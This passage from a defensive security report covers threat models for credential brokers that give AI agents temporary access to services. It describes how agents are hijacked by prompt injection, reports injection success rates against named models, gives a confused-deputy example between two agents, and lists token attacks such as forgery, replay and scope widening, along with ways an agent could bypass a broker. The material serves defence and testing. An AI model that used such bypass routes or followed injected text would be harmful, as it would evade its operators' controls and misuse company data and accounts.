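- A company can replace keys faster when one system lists them all, which reduces the harm from each stolen key.

The LiteLLM attacks don't provide a value for *q* because a company's losses depended on which version it installed and when. The company can instead try a range of values and check whether it could replace all 200 keys before an attacker had time to use the most dangerous ones.

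## Access outside the broker, outages and audit logs

A broker protects only the access that passes through it. If the operations agent's old Slack token is still in a configuration file, anyone who finds the file can post to Slack, and the broker's policy, expiry times and log won't apply. This setup lacks complete mediation, the property that every access goes through a check the program can't avoid. Dantuluri and Sundi assume complete mediation, since the broker in their design handles every tool call. It blocked all four attacks they tested, but that result doesn't cover an agent that has another way to reach its services.

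Deployers can easily leave an agent a way around the broker by accident. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) connected two agent programs to an external authorisation gateway but did not disable their built-in tools for running commands, reading files and using the web. The model performed the sensitive action with those tools, and the gateway never received a request. Kodathala treats closing this gap as the deployer's job.

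Hartman calls this threat TM-11, broker bypass, and rates it high. His entry covers only a compromised agent, but malicious code on the same machine can use the same routes.

### Where other credentials remain

Companies often add a broker to an agent that already works, so its earlier credentials may still exist in several places:

- **Environment variables and configuration files.** Setup guides for MCP servers often tell users to put keys there, and examples for PostgreSQL include a full connection string with the password.
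- **Command-line logins.** An engineer who once signed in to AWS from the agent's machine may have left a saved profile that other programs under the same user account can read.
- **Other programs on the machine.** A Jira tool server may hold its own token. Trail of Bits adds that backup software can copy configuration files to cloud storage, and that a file-reading flaw in an unrelated program can expose them.
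- **Tickets and messages.** If an engineer pastes a password into a Jira ticket, the operations agent may read it there.
- **The language model's own key.** The agent's program needs this key for every call to the model, so the operations agent really has five credentials. Infisical calls it the most important one. The key stolen from METR was of this kind.

The 2025 attack on Nx shows how much a thief can find in environment variables and common file locations. The malware searched both, collected 2,349 credentials and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories. About half of the credentials still worked, according to the original analysis, GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025). The often-quoted figure of 1,079 machines actually counts the repositories that contained a secret. Wiz, a cloud security company, found only 225 users in a sample of 250 cases, because some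 had run the malicious package more than once (*s1ngularity's Aftermath*). The number of machines may therefore be somewhat lower than 1,079.

On 28 August, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories and found 82,901 more secrets in them, including 11,168 that worked. A leftover key's rating in a threat model should therefore account for any other secrets the key gives access to.

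Configuration files also leak secrets without malware. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid. The count covers only published files, so it is weak evidence of how many secrets remain on private machines.

Data from another attack, Shai-Hulud 2, gives a better idea. Its malware ran on 6,943 machines, 59% of them build servers, and collected 33,185 unique secrets. The chart in GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) shows that 44% of the machines held more than ten. (The full report says about 30%, which matches the share with more than 20 in the same chart.)

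Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, editor settings and build output. This makes deletion unreliable, because a clean-up tool with a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, has a 43% chance of finding all eight.

### Closing the other routes

Revoking old keys is the most dependable defence, because it disables every copy at once. The easiest way to set up a broker is to move the existing keys into its vault, but all the old copies then keep working. The company should instead issue new credentials to the broker and revoke the old ones at each service. In the Nx attack, Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the repositories. After GitHub revoked tokens itself, about 5% still worked.

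Companies often put off revoking a key because copies of it may be in build systems, container images and settings that suppliers use, and nobody knows what will break. A service's record of recent use can show which programs still depend on the key. The company can then revoke it during working hours, when someone is available to fix whatever fails.

Isolation keeps the agent away from the broker's own keys. Hartman says the agent must have no network connection to the vault, no permission to read secrets, and no access to the files that hold them. Infisical runs its broker on a separate machine, because containers on one machine share an operating system kernel and a flaw in the kernel could expose the keys. It also recommends accepting connections only from the agents' private network, since strangers could use a public broker to make authenticated calls. The company should turn off any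 built-in tools that the agent doesn't need, which for the operations agent include those for running commands and reading files.

Network rules stop the agent from using a leftover key at a service it shouldn't reach directly. Infisical's broker relies on a proxy setting on the agent's machine to redirect traffic, but a program can ignore that setting. Hartman therefore recommends enforcing the route in the network, for example with a firewall. He also suggests changing DNS so that a service's name leads to the broker, but this is weaker on its own because a program can skip the lookup and connect straight to an IP address.

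Even with these rules, an attacker may be able to send data through a connection that the firewall allows, such as the one to the model provider. Hartman also acknowledges that some environments, such as shared development machines, can't enforce strict network rules. Revoking old keys is even more important in those environments.

### Resolving the contradiction over direct traffic

CB4A advises blocking direct traffic, but minting depends on that traffic. The same conflict appears in its threat model. One of Hartman's examples of a bypass is an agent that legitimately obtains a token and uses it to call the service directly before it expires. That is also step 7 of his normal procedure, so an alarm based on this example would go off every time the operations agent read a metric.

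A deployment can resolve this by allowing direct traffic only with credentials that the broker issued. Hartman suggests one way to do it, a small companion program that intercepts the agent's traffic and checks each token before forwarding the request. But that program would have to read encrypted traffic and recognise AWS keys and database logins, which makes it almost another proxy. For the operations agent, it is simpler to block the services that the broker proxies and have the others check the credential:

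| Service | Direct path from the agent | What stops an old key |
|---|---|---|
| CloudWatch | Open, through a private AWS endpoint | The endpoint accepts only the AWS role that the broker uses for this agent |
| PostgreSQL | Open, to this database only | The database accepts only logins from a group that the broker manages when the connection comes from the agent's machine |
| Jira | Closed | The firewall, and revocation of the old token |
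| Slack | Closed | The firewall, and revocation of the old token |

The private endpoint also blocks a way to steal data. If the agent's machine could reach all of AWS, malicious code on it could use the attacker's keys to copy data to the attacker's own AWS account.

The threat model can then define a bypass as any use of a credential that the broker didn't issue, or any use of a broker-issued credential on a machine other than the agent's. Under this definition, the broker's routine issuing of credentials no longer counts as an attack.

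### When part of the broker fails

A broker that refuses requests when one of its parts stops working is said to fail closed. One that lets them through fails open. Hartman forbids failing open and gives a rule for each part:

| Part that fails | Rule in CB4A | Effect on the operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy decision point | No new credentials | It can use a minted token until the token expires |
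| Credential delivery point or vault | No new credentials | The same, but Jira and Slack stop at once if the proxy can't get their tokens |
| Audit log | No new credentials | It gets no new tokens, although every other part works |
| Approval service | Routine requests continue; the broker refuses the rest | It can still raise an alert but can't read an extra table |
| SPIRE | No new identities; existing ones remain valid | It can work until its identity expires, after an hour at most by default |

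The rule that the broker must refuse any request it can't log has the clearest drawback, because an attacker who fills the log's storage can stop every agent in the company. But without the rule, the same attacker could act unrecorded. The broker can reduce the risk of an outage by writing to two separate logs and refusing requests only if neither accepts the entry.

Hartman's rules don't cover the stores that the policy decision point reads. If the decision point loses contact with the list of blocked agents, it might keep using an old copy and approve an agent that an administrator has just blocked. It should therefore refuse requests once its copy is older than a set limit, such as five minutes.

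A broker that fails closed is unavailable more often when it depends on more parts. Issuing a new credential requires the policy decision point, the credential delivery point, the vault and the audit log. If each works 99.9% of the time and their outages don't overlap, all four are up 99.6% of the time. Agents would then be unable to get new credentials for about 35 hours a year, compared with about nine hours if the broker depended on only one part.

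Outages push people to build undocumented ways around the broker so they can keep working (TM-9). Suppose the vault fails at night and the on-call engineer puts a Slack token in the agent's settings so that alerts resume. The vault recovers, nobody removes the token, and malicious code finds it a year later. A threat model should spell out this path because it leads directly to broker bypass. Hartman describes the residual risk only as a "governance and compliance issue".

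GitGuardian's figures suggest that such shortcuts are common, though they aren't specific to brokers. In 2025, 28% of the incidents it recorded inside companies began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence. It rated 56.7% of these critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. GitGuardian says people often share secrets in these tools while fixing an urgent problem.

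### Emergency access

CB4A's two-person emergency access gives engineers an approved alternative to these shortcuts. It skips the policy decision point, but the broker still records it.

CB4A's emergency access procedure helps when only one particular part of the four that every request needs has failed. If the delivery point or vault has failed, the broker can't supply a credential, however many people approve the request. CB4A's minimum version requires the broker to fail closed but doesn't include emergency access, which appears only at the next feature level. A company that installs the minimum version is therefore under pressure to work around the broker during an outage but has no approved way to do so.

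Hartman doesn't explain how the credential delivery point would recognise an emergency approval, since it normally accepts only decisions signed by the policy decision point. A workable procedure would be:

1. Two engineers sign the same request with their own security keys. The request names the service, the action and the incident.
2. The credential delivery point checks that the signatures belong to two different people on a short list of authorised engineers.
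3. It records the request and issues a credential to one of the engineers.
4. The credential expires within 30 minutes, and any extension needs two new signatures.
5. A third person reviews what the engineers did and checks that they left no credential behind.

The credential should go to an engineer, not the agent, because a hijacked agent may have caused the outage. If the vault or delivery point has failed, engineers can open tickets and post messages from their own accounts while the agent stays off. The CloudWatch alarm outside the broker will still notify them of serious problems.

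The company also needs a second person who can sign at night, because an on-call engineer who can't reach one will be tempted to bypass the two-person rule. Frequent use of emergency access is a sign that the policy is too strict or the broker too unreliable.

### Protecting the audit log

In TM-7, audit log compromise, an attacker changes log entries or prevents the broker from writing them. Hartman rates the threat high and keeps the log in separate storage, where the broker can add entries but not change existing ones. The people who run the broker shouldn't administer that storage, or one malicious administrator could misuse a credential and erase the evidence.

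Hash chaining makes changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. For each entry *e*ₙ, the log stores

*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint stored with the previous entry. If an attacker alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and correcting it breaks the match at entry 501, and so on to the end of the log.

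However, an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint. An attacker can also delete the newest entries and leave a valid, shorter chain. Kodathala notes that a complete rewrite can be detected only if someone keeps the latest fingerprint elsewhere. In Ganesan's design, the agent's authenticator includes the latest fingerprint in each signed request, so every service the agent calls holds a copy. A company can get a similar benefit by sending the fingerprint to a separate system every ten minutes. An attacker could then rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries without detection.

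CB4A includes hash chaining only at its highest feature level, although its general description of the log presents hash chaining as standard. Anyone writing a threat model should therefore check that the installed broker has it.

A hash chain also can't reveal that the broker never wrote an entry. An attacker who controls the credential delivery point could use a stored key and record nothing, so the evidence has to come from outside the broker. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user's software, the agent and the service each keep their own records and link them with shared identifiers. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a stronger version, designed to withstand an attacker who controls the company's own logs and network. Each service signs a receipt for the call it received, and a public log stores the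 receipt. If a service doesn't issue receipts, the company can use that service's ordinary records.

### One unmatched Slack message

Reconciliation means comparing the broker's log with each service's own record and investigating any differences. When the proxy posts a message, Slack returns an identifier for it, which the proxy can log. The company can later compare those identifiers with the messages in the channel. For example:

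| Time | Broker's log | Slack's record |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Posted an alert, message A | Message A from the agent's account |
| 02:16 | Posted an alert, message B | Message B from the agent's account |
| 02:41 | No entry | Message C from the agent's account |

Message C came from the agent's account, but the broker has no record of it. There are several possible causes:

- Someone used an old Slack token that the company never revoked.
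- Someone stole the current token, perhaps from the proxy's logs.
- An engineer used a token directly to work around an outage.
- An attacker used the token inside the broker and prevented it from writing the entry.

The company can narrow these down by checking which tokens were valid at 02:41 and asking the on-call engineer. If Slack accepts the app's tokens only from the broker's network address, the first three become unlikely, and the company should treat the broker as compromised. Either way, it should replace the current token and revoke any old ones.

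Services that the agent calls directly need a different comparison, because one token can cover many calls. Each call in AWS's log should match a temporary key that the broker issued to this agent and that was still valid when the call was made. CB4A's log format has no field for the issued credential, so the company has to add one for an identifier such as the AWS access key ID or the database login name. The company also has to turn on any logs it needs that are off by default, such as PostgreSQL's query logs.

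The company should also search each service's log for calls made from the agent's machine under accounts other than the agent's own. A common way to bypass the broker is to use a login that an engineer left saved on that machine. The service records those calls under the engineer's name, so matching only the agent's accounts would miss them.

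## Comparing the threat model with one for a service account

Whether a broker makes the operations agent safer depends on what the broker replaces. Hartman compares it with an agent that holds long-lived keys, which almost any change would improve on. A service account, the non-human account with preset permissions that conventional software uses, is harder to improve on. The company could give the agent such an account at each of its four services instead of installing a broker.

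### Three ways to run the operations agent

- Static keys: the agent holds its original four long-lived credentials, and some allow more than it needs.
- Service accounts: the agent has its own account at each service, with permissions that an administrator fixed in advance. AWS gives the agent's machine temporary keys that can only read metrics. PostgreSQL accepts the agent's one-hour SPIRE certificate in place of a password and lets it read only the health tables. The Jira account can create tickets in one project, and the Slack app belongs only to the on-call channel. Access tokens for Jira and Slack expire, but the agent's program also holds the refresh tokens that replace them.
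- Broker: the agent gets temporary credentials for AWS and PostgreSQL, and a proxy adds the stored Jira and Slack tokens to its requests.

The table shows how each failure changes when the company installs the broker:

| Failure | Compared with static keys | Compared with service accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked program | Better: the attacker loses whatever the keys allowed beyond the agent's job, such as deleting Jira projects | Unchanged for AWS and PostgreSQL; better for Jira and Slack, where the proxy can restrict the content of a call |
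| Stolen token | Better: credentials on the agent's machine soon expire or work only through the broker | Better for Jira and Slack, because their refresh tokens leave the agent's machine; little changed for AWS and PostgreSQL |
| Excess permission | Better: the policy can allow less than the keys did | Unchanged for daily work; better for rare needs, such as reading an extra table for a minute during an outage |
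| Approval error | New: nobody approved individual requests before | New, for the same reason |
| Central breach | New: the agent's keys were on its own machine | New, or worse if the company already kept tokens in a secrets manager, because the broker adds an account that can create database logins |
| Bypass | New: there was no check to get around, and an old key that still works cancels the improvement | Worse: old keys threaten both arrangements, but outages at the broker tempt engineers to create more |
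| Unclear attribution | Better if the keys belonged to a person or to several agents | Slightly better: the services already record the agent's own account, and the broker adds who approved each request |
| Outage | New: the agent worked whenever the service did | Worse: the agent already depended on SPIRE, and now it also depends on the broker's policy, vault and log |

Compared with static keys, the broker mitigates four of these eight failures and introduces the other four. Its drawbacks are much the same when it is compared with service accounts, but most of its benefits are then limited to Jira, Slack and occasional access to extra data. A company with static keys could therefore get most of a broker's benefit from dedicated accounts with narrow permissions and tokens that expire.

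The baseline also affects how secure the broker has to be. In the earlier example of 50 agents with four keys each, assuming short-lived tokens did no harm, the broker broke even with static keys at a 10% yearly chance of a break-in to the broker. With service accounts, a compromised agent exposes only two long-lived credentials, the refresh tokens for Jira and Slack, so the broker breaks even at 5%.

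### What is new about an agent as an account holder

Hartman gives four reasons why agents need something other than the usual arrangements between services:

- Agents decide which services to call, whereas a conventional service follows a fixed pattern.
- Attackers can hijack agents through text.
- The scope an agent needs can change from one task to the next, for example from writing in Slack to administering GitHub.
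- Agents act for users who aren't present for each action.

Only the first two apply to the operations agent. It always uses the same four services, and it works for the company rather than for an absent user.

The most important difference is that an attacker can hijack an agent through text. Conventional software can also misuse its authority for an outsider, as the flaw in Microsoft's Defender scanner showed, but a programmer can fix such a flaw in the code, while no known fix stops every prompt injection.

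An agent's freedom to choose its calls also makes its account harder to review. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that an agent's possible actions depend on its list of tools as well as its model. If someone adds an email tool, or a tool server changes its descriptions, the agent can do new things without any change to its code. A company that reviews permissions only when it releases new code would miss these changes. The paper recommends a fresh approval whenever a tool is added or changed, and that rule is as necessary for service accounts as it is for brokers.

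An OpenID Foundation community group's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar problem with instructions. Two agents with the same model can behave very differently if their standing instructions differ, but identity systems can't record that difference. A threat model should treat a change to these instructions like a change to code.

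*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that agents can delegate to other agents, which conventional service accounts don't do. The operations agent has this problem only if it uses sub-agents.

Scheduled jobs have acted for absent users for decades, and refresh tokens exist partly for this purpose, so the practice is less new than Hartman suggests. But it can be harder to tell whose permissions an agent should use. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an assistant in a Slack channel with twelve members who have different levels of access. OAuth is designed for one person to grant access to one application, so it provides no way to determine whose permissions apply.

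In *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, an April 2026 interview in Help Net Security, Itamar Apelblat, head of the agent-security company Token Security, imagines a more dangerous case. One agent in a support system reads customers' tickets, and another can reset any customer's login. When a ticket asks for a reset of account 91024, the first agent passes the request to the second, which resets the login. Neither checks that the sender owns the account. Separate service accounts for the two agents wouldn't prevent this, and neither would a broker that checks only which agent is asking. The request has to carry the customer's verified identity so that the account system can compare it with the account number.

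Some traits that supposedly set agents apart are shared by other software. *AI Identity* notes that, unlike a human user, an agent is easy to copy and may run too briefly for a normal login session. The same is true of any program in a container, and workload identity already handles this by giving each running copy its own certificate.

### The case for treating agents as workloads

Kasselman and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Hartman. They treat an agent as a workload, a running program of the kind companies already identify with SPIFFE and authorise with OAuth. Their draft explains how to combine existing standards for agents and defines no new protocols. The six work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity, Zscaler and Defakto Security, several of which sell identity products built on those standards.

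The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has more standing than CB4A. According to its status record, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted it by September 2026 and replaced it with the group's own version. It is not yet a standard.

Under this approach, the operations agent would use its workload identity to request a token from each service's authorization server. This is close to the service account arrangement and needs no central vault.

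Hartman and Kasselman agree on most of the controls:

| Question | Hartman | Kasselman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How does the agent prove its identity? | A SPIFFE identity that SPIRE issues after checking the agent | A SPIFFE identity or an equivalent, issued after a similar check |
| May the agent use static keys? | Only for old services with no alternative | No; they call static keys an antipattern for agent identity |
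| How long do credentials last? | Seconds to minutes for access, an hour by default for identity | A short time, with no set limit |
| How does a person approve a risky action? | Through a notification outside the agent | Through the authorization server, for example on the user's phone |
| What must the log contain? | The agent, service, action, decision and approver | The agent, user, resource, action and decision, and any later revocation |
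| Who decides on access? | The company's broker, for every service | Each service's authorization server |
| Where are long-lived credentials? | In the broker's vault | Nowhere, if the service supports the standards |

The main disagreement is in the last two rows. Without a shared vault, an attacker cannot steal every service's keys from one place, but the identity system is still a central target.

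The approach also depends on what each service accepts. AWS and PostgreSQL can work this way now, but someone still has to store tokens for Jira and Slack. For older or proprietary services, Kasselman and colleagues let the agent exchange its identity for another credential. If a service can't take part in such an exchange, some component has to keep the service's long-lived token and decide when the agent may use it, which makes that component a broker.

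The same problem arises with the language model itself. The OpenID Foundation noted in March 2026 that direct access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still required an API key. Some companies therefore run a gateway just to keep this key away from their agents. A company that uses a model through AWS can avoid the key, because AWS accepts the agent's role instead.

A company can also combine the two approaches. Sweeney's broker, for example, needs no new token formats or changes to authorization servers. On the working group's mailing list in June, Bu (2026) proposed separating the part of an agent that plans in natural language from the part that uses credentials. If prompt injection compromises the planning part, the credential-using part can still enforce a narrower policy. A proxying broker makes the same separation by running the credential-using part on another machine.

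The workload draft's main weakness for someone writing a threat model is that it barely contains one. *AI Identity* observed in April that the draft's security section still read "TODO Security". The July version replaces that placeholder with two short paragraphs that mostly refer readers to the security sections of the standards it uses. It doesn't list any threats, so an author who borrows its controls still has to work out which threats they address.

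### Can a company set an agent's permissions in advance?

Artis (2026) argues in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* that a service account is unsuitable for any agent because nobody can set an agent's permissions before it runs. He says an agent may take a different path each time it does the same task, so a company can't know which credentials it will need. He proposes a broker that issues credentials for each task, based on his own design.

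That design depends on permissions set in advance. The broker checks each request against a "permission ceiling", the most that the application may ever grant, and an agent can't widen its scope by renewing its token. Apelblat takes a similar position in his interview, saying that an agent's purpose has to become concrete limits on the systems it may touch and the kinds of action it may take, and that the agent should not decide for itself how to handle a request outside those limits.

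A company can therefore set the maximum access in advance, but it can't predict which part of it each task will use. A service account always holds the maximum, while a broker can limit each grant to what the agent requests. The difference is small for the operations agent, because a single anomaly can require all four services. It is large for a coding agent like the one in Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, whose user owned 48 private repositories, because most of the agent's tasks need only one or two repositories.

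Even then, the broker limits a hijacked agent only if it would refuse or question some of the agent's requests. One way to test this is to list every permission a service account would need over a month, then cross out those the broker would approve automatically. The broker protects the remaining permissions from a hijacked agent. For the operations agent, these might be only a few extra database tables.

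Artis also calculates how long static permissions outlast the tasks they were issued for. He imagines 100 agents that finish tasks in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens. Over 1,000 cycles a day, he says, these tokens stay valid for a total of 21,666 agent-hours after their tasks have ended. But a day has time for only 720 two-minute cycles, which would reduce the total to 15,600. The figure also assumes that every task gets a new token. If each agent used its token until it expired, only about 100 tokens would be valid at any moment, for a total of 2,400 agent-hours a day, and the agents would be working throughout. The calculation is a reason to match a token's lifetime to its task, but it doesn't show that permissions have to be unpredictable.

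### How companies set up agents today

Well-run service accounts may be uncommon. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes typical service accounts as having long-lived credentials in configuration files and permissions that nobody reviews. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that companies don't replace the credentials of non-human accounts often enough. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing such accounts, commissioned the survey behind that report.

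Agents may be repeating the pattern seen with service accounts. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* covers "agentic chatbots", assistants such as custom GPTs and Copilot agents that users have connected to company systems or data. It reports that 65.4% of them had never been used but still had active access. Of the external actions these chatbots could take, 51% relied on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. Apelblat compares the unused chatbots to service accounts that no longer have an owner. He attributes the hard-coded credentials to speed and to business users who know passwords and API keys but not OAuth.

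Token Security sells tools for finding and controlling agents, so it benefits from alarming figures. The data come from its customers, who may not be typical, and it gives no sample size. Help Net Security also describes the first figure too precisely, saying that the unused chatbots hold live credentials. Token Security says only that their access is active, and it counts uploaded files as access, so some of these chatbots may hold no credential.

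Neither percentage applies to the operations agent, which runs as a background service. Token Security calls this a production agent and says it is the only type that always needs its own account, because there is no person whose login it could use.

Local agents, which run on employees' computers, are the most common type in Token Security's data, at 68.6% of the total. A local agent uses the employee's own permissions, so other services record its actions as the employee's. This fourth arrangement can be worse for attribution than static keys, because a static key may at least belong to a separate account.

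The OpenID Foundation's group considers this sharing of credentials the most pressing security threat from agents. Its members report that private equity firms let AI assistants log in to email and document systems as partners of the firm, and that insurers let agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If something goes wrong, investigators can't tell whether the person or the agent did it. The group's most important recommendation is to give every agent its own identity, and both service accounts and brokers can do this.

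These are members' accounts, without counts, and the submission recommends login standards that the Foundation itself publishes. But the examples are specific and fit the way local agents work. Members also saw production systems that kept tokens with four-month lifetimes in a vault for agents to use, and a vault does little good if the tokens it hands out last that long.

Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* supports the same view. It includes a study of plugins for Microsoft's Copilot and concludes that most methods of connecting agents to company data without a user's login, to which Okta sells an alternative, are unsuitable for production. All of these sources have something to gain from the problem, but Skverer's count of static keys among MCP servers, also from a security vendor, used public code that anyone can check.

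A company may not know which agents it has. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82% reported unknown AI agents in their companies' systems. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. A broker can't protect an agent that nobody has connected to it, so a company should look for its agents before it buys a broker.

### When a service account is enough

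A service account is enough when the agent makes a fixed set of calls to a service that can enforce narrow permissions and issue short-lived credentials. A broker is worth its added risk when it can withhold dangerous access that the agent rarely needs, or enforce a limit that the service can't. Some examples:

| Agent | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One that reads CloudWatch metrics and saves a daily summary in AWS | Service account | AWS can enforce every limit, so a broker would add a central target and more outages for almost no benefit |
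| The operations agent, doing only its routine work | Service accounts for AWS and PostgreSQL; a proxy for Jira and Slack | The proxy keeps two refresh tokens off the agent's machine and can check the content of messages |
| A coding agent whose user owns 48 private repositories | Broker | Each task needs only a few repositories, and the broker can ask a person before adding another |
| An assistant that uses 200 employees' own Jira and Slack accounts | Broker | The agent's machine would otherwise hold up to 400 refresh tokens |
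| One that needs an old service whose only key allows everything | Proxying broker | The proxy can block calls that the service itself would accept |

For the operations agent, this mixed arrangement is simpler than routing access to all four services through the broker. The broker no longer needs the powerful account that creates database logins. An attacker who broke into the broker would get a Jira token for one project and a Slack token for one channel.

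A service account's fixed permissions are a drawback during an unusual outage, when the agent needs a table they don't cover. A database administrator has to grant access by hand and remember to remove it, whereas a broker lets the on-call engineer approve access for a minute. The manual change is reasonable if this happens once a year, but if it happens every week, someone will probably leave the permission in place, and the company should use the broker for PostgreSQL too.

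The choice also depends on which broker the company can run. CB4A's minimum version has no proxy, human approval or key-bound tokens, so the operations agent would receive ordinary bearer tokens for Jira and Slack, and nothing would check its messages. The refresh tokens would stay in the vault and the company would get a central log, but it would also take on the risk of a central breach. A company that can't go beyond the minimum version should use service accounts for this agent until it can.

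## Rating the threats and testing the defences

A company can't fix every weakness in its broker at once, so its threat model has to rank the threats. Hartman's severity ratings barely separate CB4A's eleven threats. He rates one critical, eight high, one medium to high and one medium, and gives no likelihoods. Approver spoofing therefore has the same rating as broker bypass, although an attacker needs an engineer's security key to forge a signed approval and may need only a forgotten configuration file to bypass the broker.

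### Adding likelihood and existing defences

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) rates likelihood as well as impact. According to an overview on ICANN's website, the method splits likelihood into the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack then does harm, given the system's weaknesses and defences.

For the operations agent, suppose there is a 50% chance each year that a customer plants instructions in the database and tries 15 times. Anthropic measured success rates for 15 attempts of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, the yearly chance of a hijack would be 1% with Opus 5 and 10% with Sol. A customer would probably succeed less often than Anthropic's selected attacks, but a company should still rate this threat again when it changes models, because the risk differs tenfold between these two.

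The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* criticises NIST's likelihood scales for allowing a loss to be rated more likely than the attack that causes it. The institute promotes its own method, but the rule that a loss can't be more likely than its attack is sound. Multiplying the chance of an attack by the chance that it causes a loss, as in this example, always satisfies that rule.

The next table applies this to the operations agent, which uses minted credentials for AWS and PostgreSQL and reaches Jira and Slack through a proxy. "Likely" means a yearly chance of harm above 50% without the listed defences, "possible" means 5% to 50%, and "unlikely" means below 5%. The ratings are illustrative judgements.

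| Threat | Hartman's severity | Chance of harm without the defences | Defences | Priority with the defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of permitted access | Not listed | Possible | Fixed alert form; no access to customer-written text | Medium |
| TM-1, broker compromise | Critical | Unknown | Fixed limit for each agent; restricted outgoing connections | High, because every agent's keys are at stake |
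| TM-2, revocation failure | High | Possible | Short lifetimes; a program that closes database connections | Medium |
| TM-3, token theft | High | Possible | Key-bound broker tokens; AWS keys that work only from the company's network | Low |
| TM-4, approval errors | High | Unlikely, because this agent rarely needs approval | Limits on requests; test requests | Low |
| TM-5, false justification | Medium | Unlikely | A description written by the broker | Low |
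| TM-6, combined permissions | High | Possible | Tickets with fixed fields | Medium |
| TM-7, log tampering | High | Unlikely | Separate storage and administrators | Low |
| TM-8, policy engine injection | Medium to high | Unlikely | Fixed data types; a short list of valid requests | Low |
| TM-9, workarounds during outages | High | Likely | Emergency access; an alarm outside the broker | High until a drill shows that engineers use them |
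| TM-10, approver spoofing | High | Unlikely | Signed answers | Low |
| TM-11, broker bypass | High | Likely while old keys still work | Firewall; revocation of old keys | High until the company has revoked them |

Of Hartman's eight high threats, two are still rated high, two are now medium and four are low. The two that remain high are those that ordinary staff can trigger by accident. The ranking would be different for another agent. For example, a coding agent that often asks for access to extra repositories would need a higher rating for approval errors.

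The low ratings depend on defences that may not work. OWASP deals with this in AIVSS, a scoring system for agents that is still at version 0.8. Its formula is

score = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

where *B* is the technical severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, *F* adds up to ten points for traits such as autonomy and memory, *T* reflects whether attackers already exploit the flaw, and *M* reflects the defences. *M* is 1 by default. It falls to 0.83 for incomplete or unvalidated defences, and to 0.67 only for defences that someone has validated and that work consistently in real conditions.

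Suppose a flaw has a *B* of 6, the operations agent has an *F* of 4.5, and a working exploit exists, which makes *T* 0.97. The score is 7.7 (high) without defences, 6.4 (medium) with unvalidated defences and 5.2 (medium) with validated ones.

The rule about unvalidated defences is more useful than the score. Likelihood has little effect on the score. In this example, changing *T* from active attacks to a theoretical flaw lowers it only from 7.8 to 6.9. Even the best possible defence reduces a score by only a third, a limit that OWASP calls provisional and set by consensus. OWASP advises comparing bands such as "high" and "medium" and ignoring small decimal differences.

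### A 160-line broker under attack

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker in about 160 lines of Python and then attacked it. The broker issues signed tokens that list what the holder may do, and each delegation can only add restrictions. For every call, it checks the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, whether the token belongs to the calling program, and whether it permits the action.

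For comparison, they wrote a default runtime modelled on common agent frameworks. Its main agent gets one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to sub-agents, and the model decides whether each action is allowed. They ran the same four attacks on both systems, then tested the broker further:

| Test | Default runtime | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy, stolen token, extra permissions, compromised sub-agent | All four attacks succeed | Blocks all four |
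| 11 attacks on the broker's own design | Not tested | Resists all 11 |
| 200,000 random or altered tokens | Not tested | Accepts none |
| Actions a compromised sub-agent can reach, out of 8,100 | All 8,100 in each of 2,000 scenarios | 1.5 on average over the same scenarios |
| A stolen token presented with the victim's workload identity | Not tested | The attack succeeds |

In the 11 attacks, they tried to:

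- forge a token from nothing, or with a guessed secret
- remove a restriction, widen one, or bind a stolen token to another program
- obtain a wider token through an exchange, or delegate a token that belongs to another program
- replay a stolen token, use an expired one, or use one derived from a revoked token
- get a token with a malformed restriction accepted

These are good tests to copy because each has a clear right answer. The test with 200,000 random tokens is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any working signature check would reject them. It mainly checks for mistakes in how the broker reads tokens.

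The 1.5 is the average size of the tasks that the scenarios gave to sub-agents, and the 8,100 is the size of the artificial environment. Doubling the environment would double the apparent improvement without changing the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and emphasise that the sub-agent's reach depends only on its task. The default runtime is also an easy baseline, because a sub-agent with its own narrow service account would reach far fewer than 8,100 actions.

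The results have other limits. VotalAI, the researchers' employer, sells a product based on the same principles, and the researchers have not released the broker's code, so nobody else can repeat the tests. They assumed that the infrastructure is sound and chose attacks that match the requirements they designed the broker to meet. They tested the broker without a live model. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, but a real broker could take longer because it may also have to contact a vault, a log and a person.

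The successful attack with a stolen identity is the most useful result for a threat model. Dantuluri and Sundi report it as a design assumption, not a flaw. For the operations agent, it means that every key-bound token is no more secure than the agent's identity key.

### What "confused deputy blocked" means

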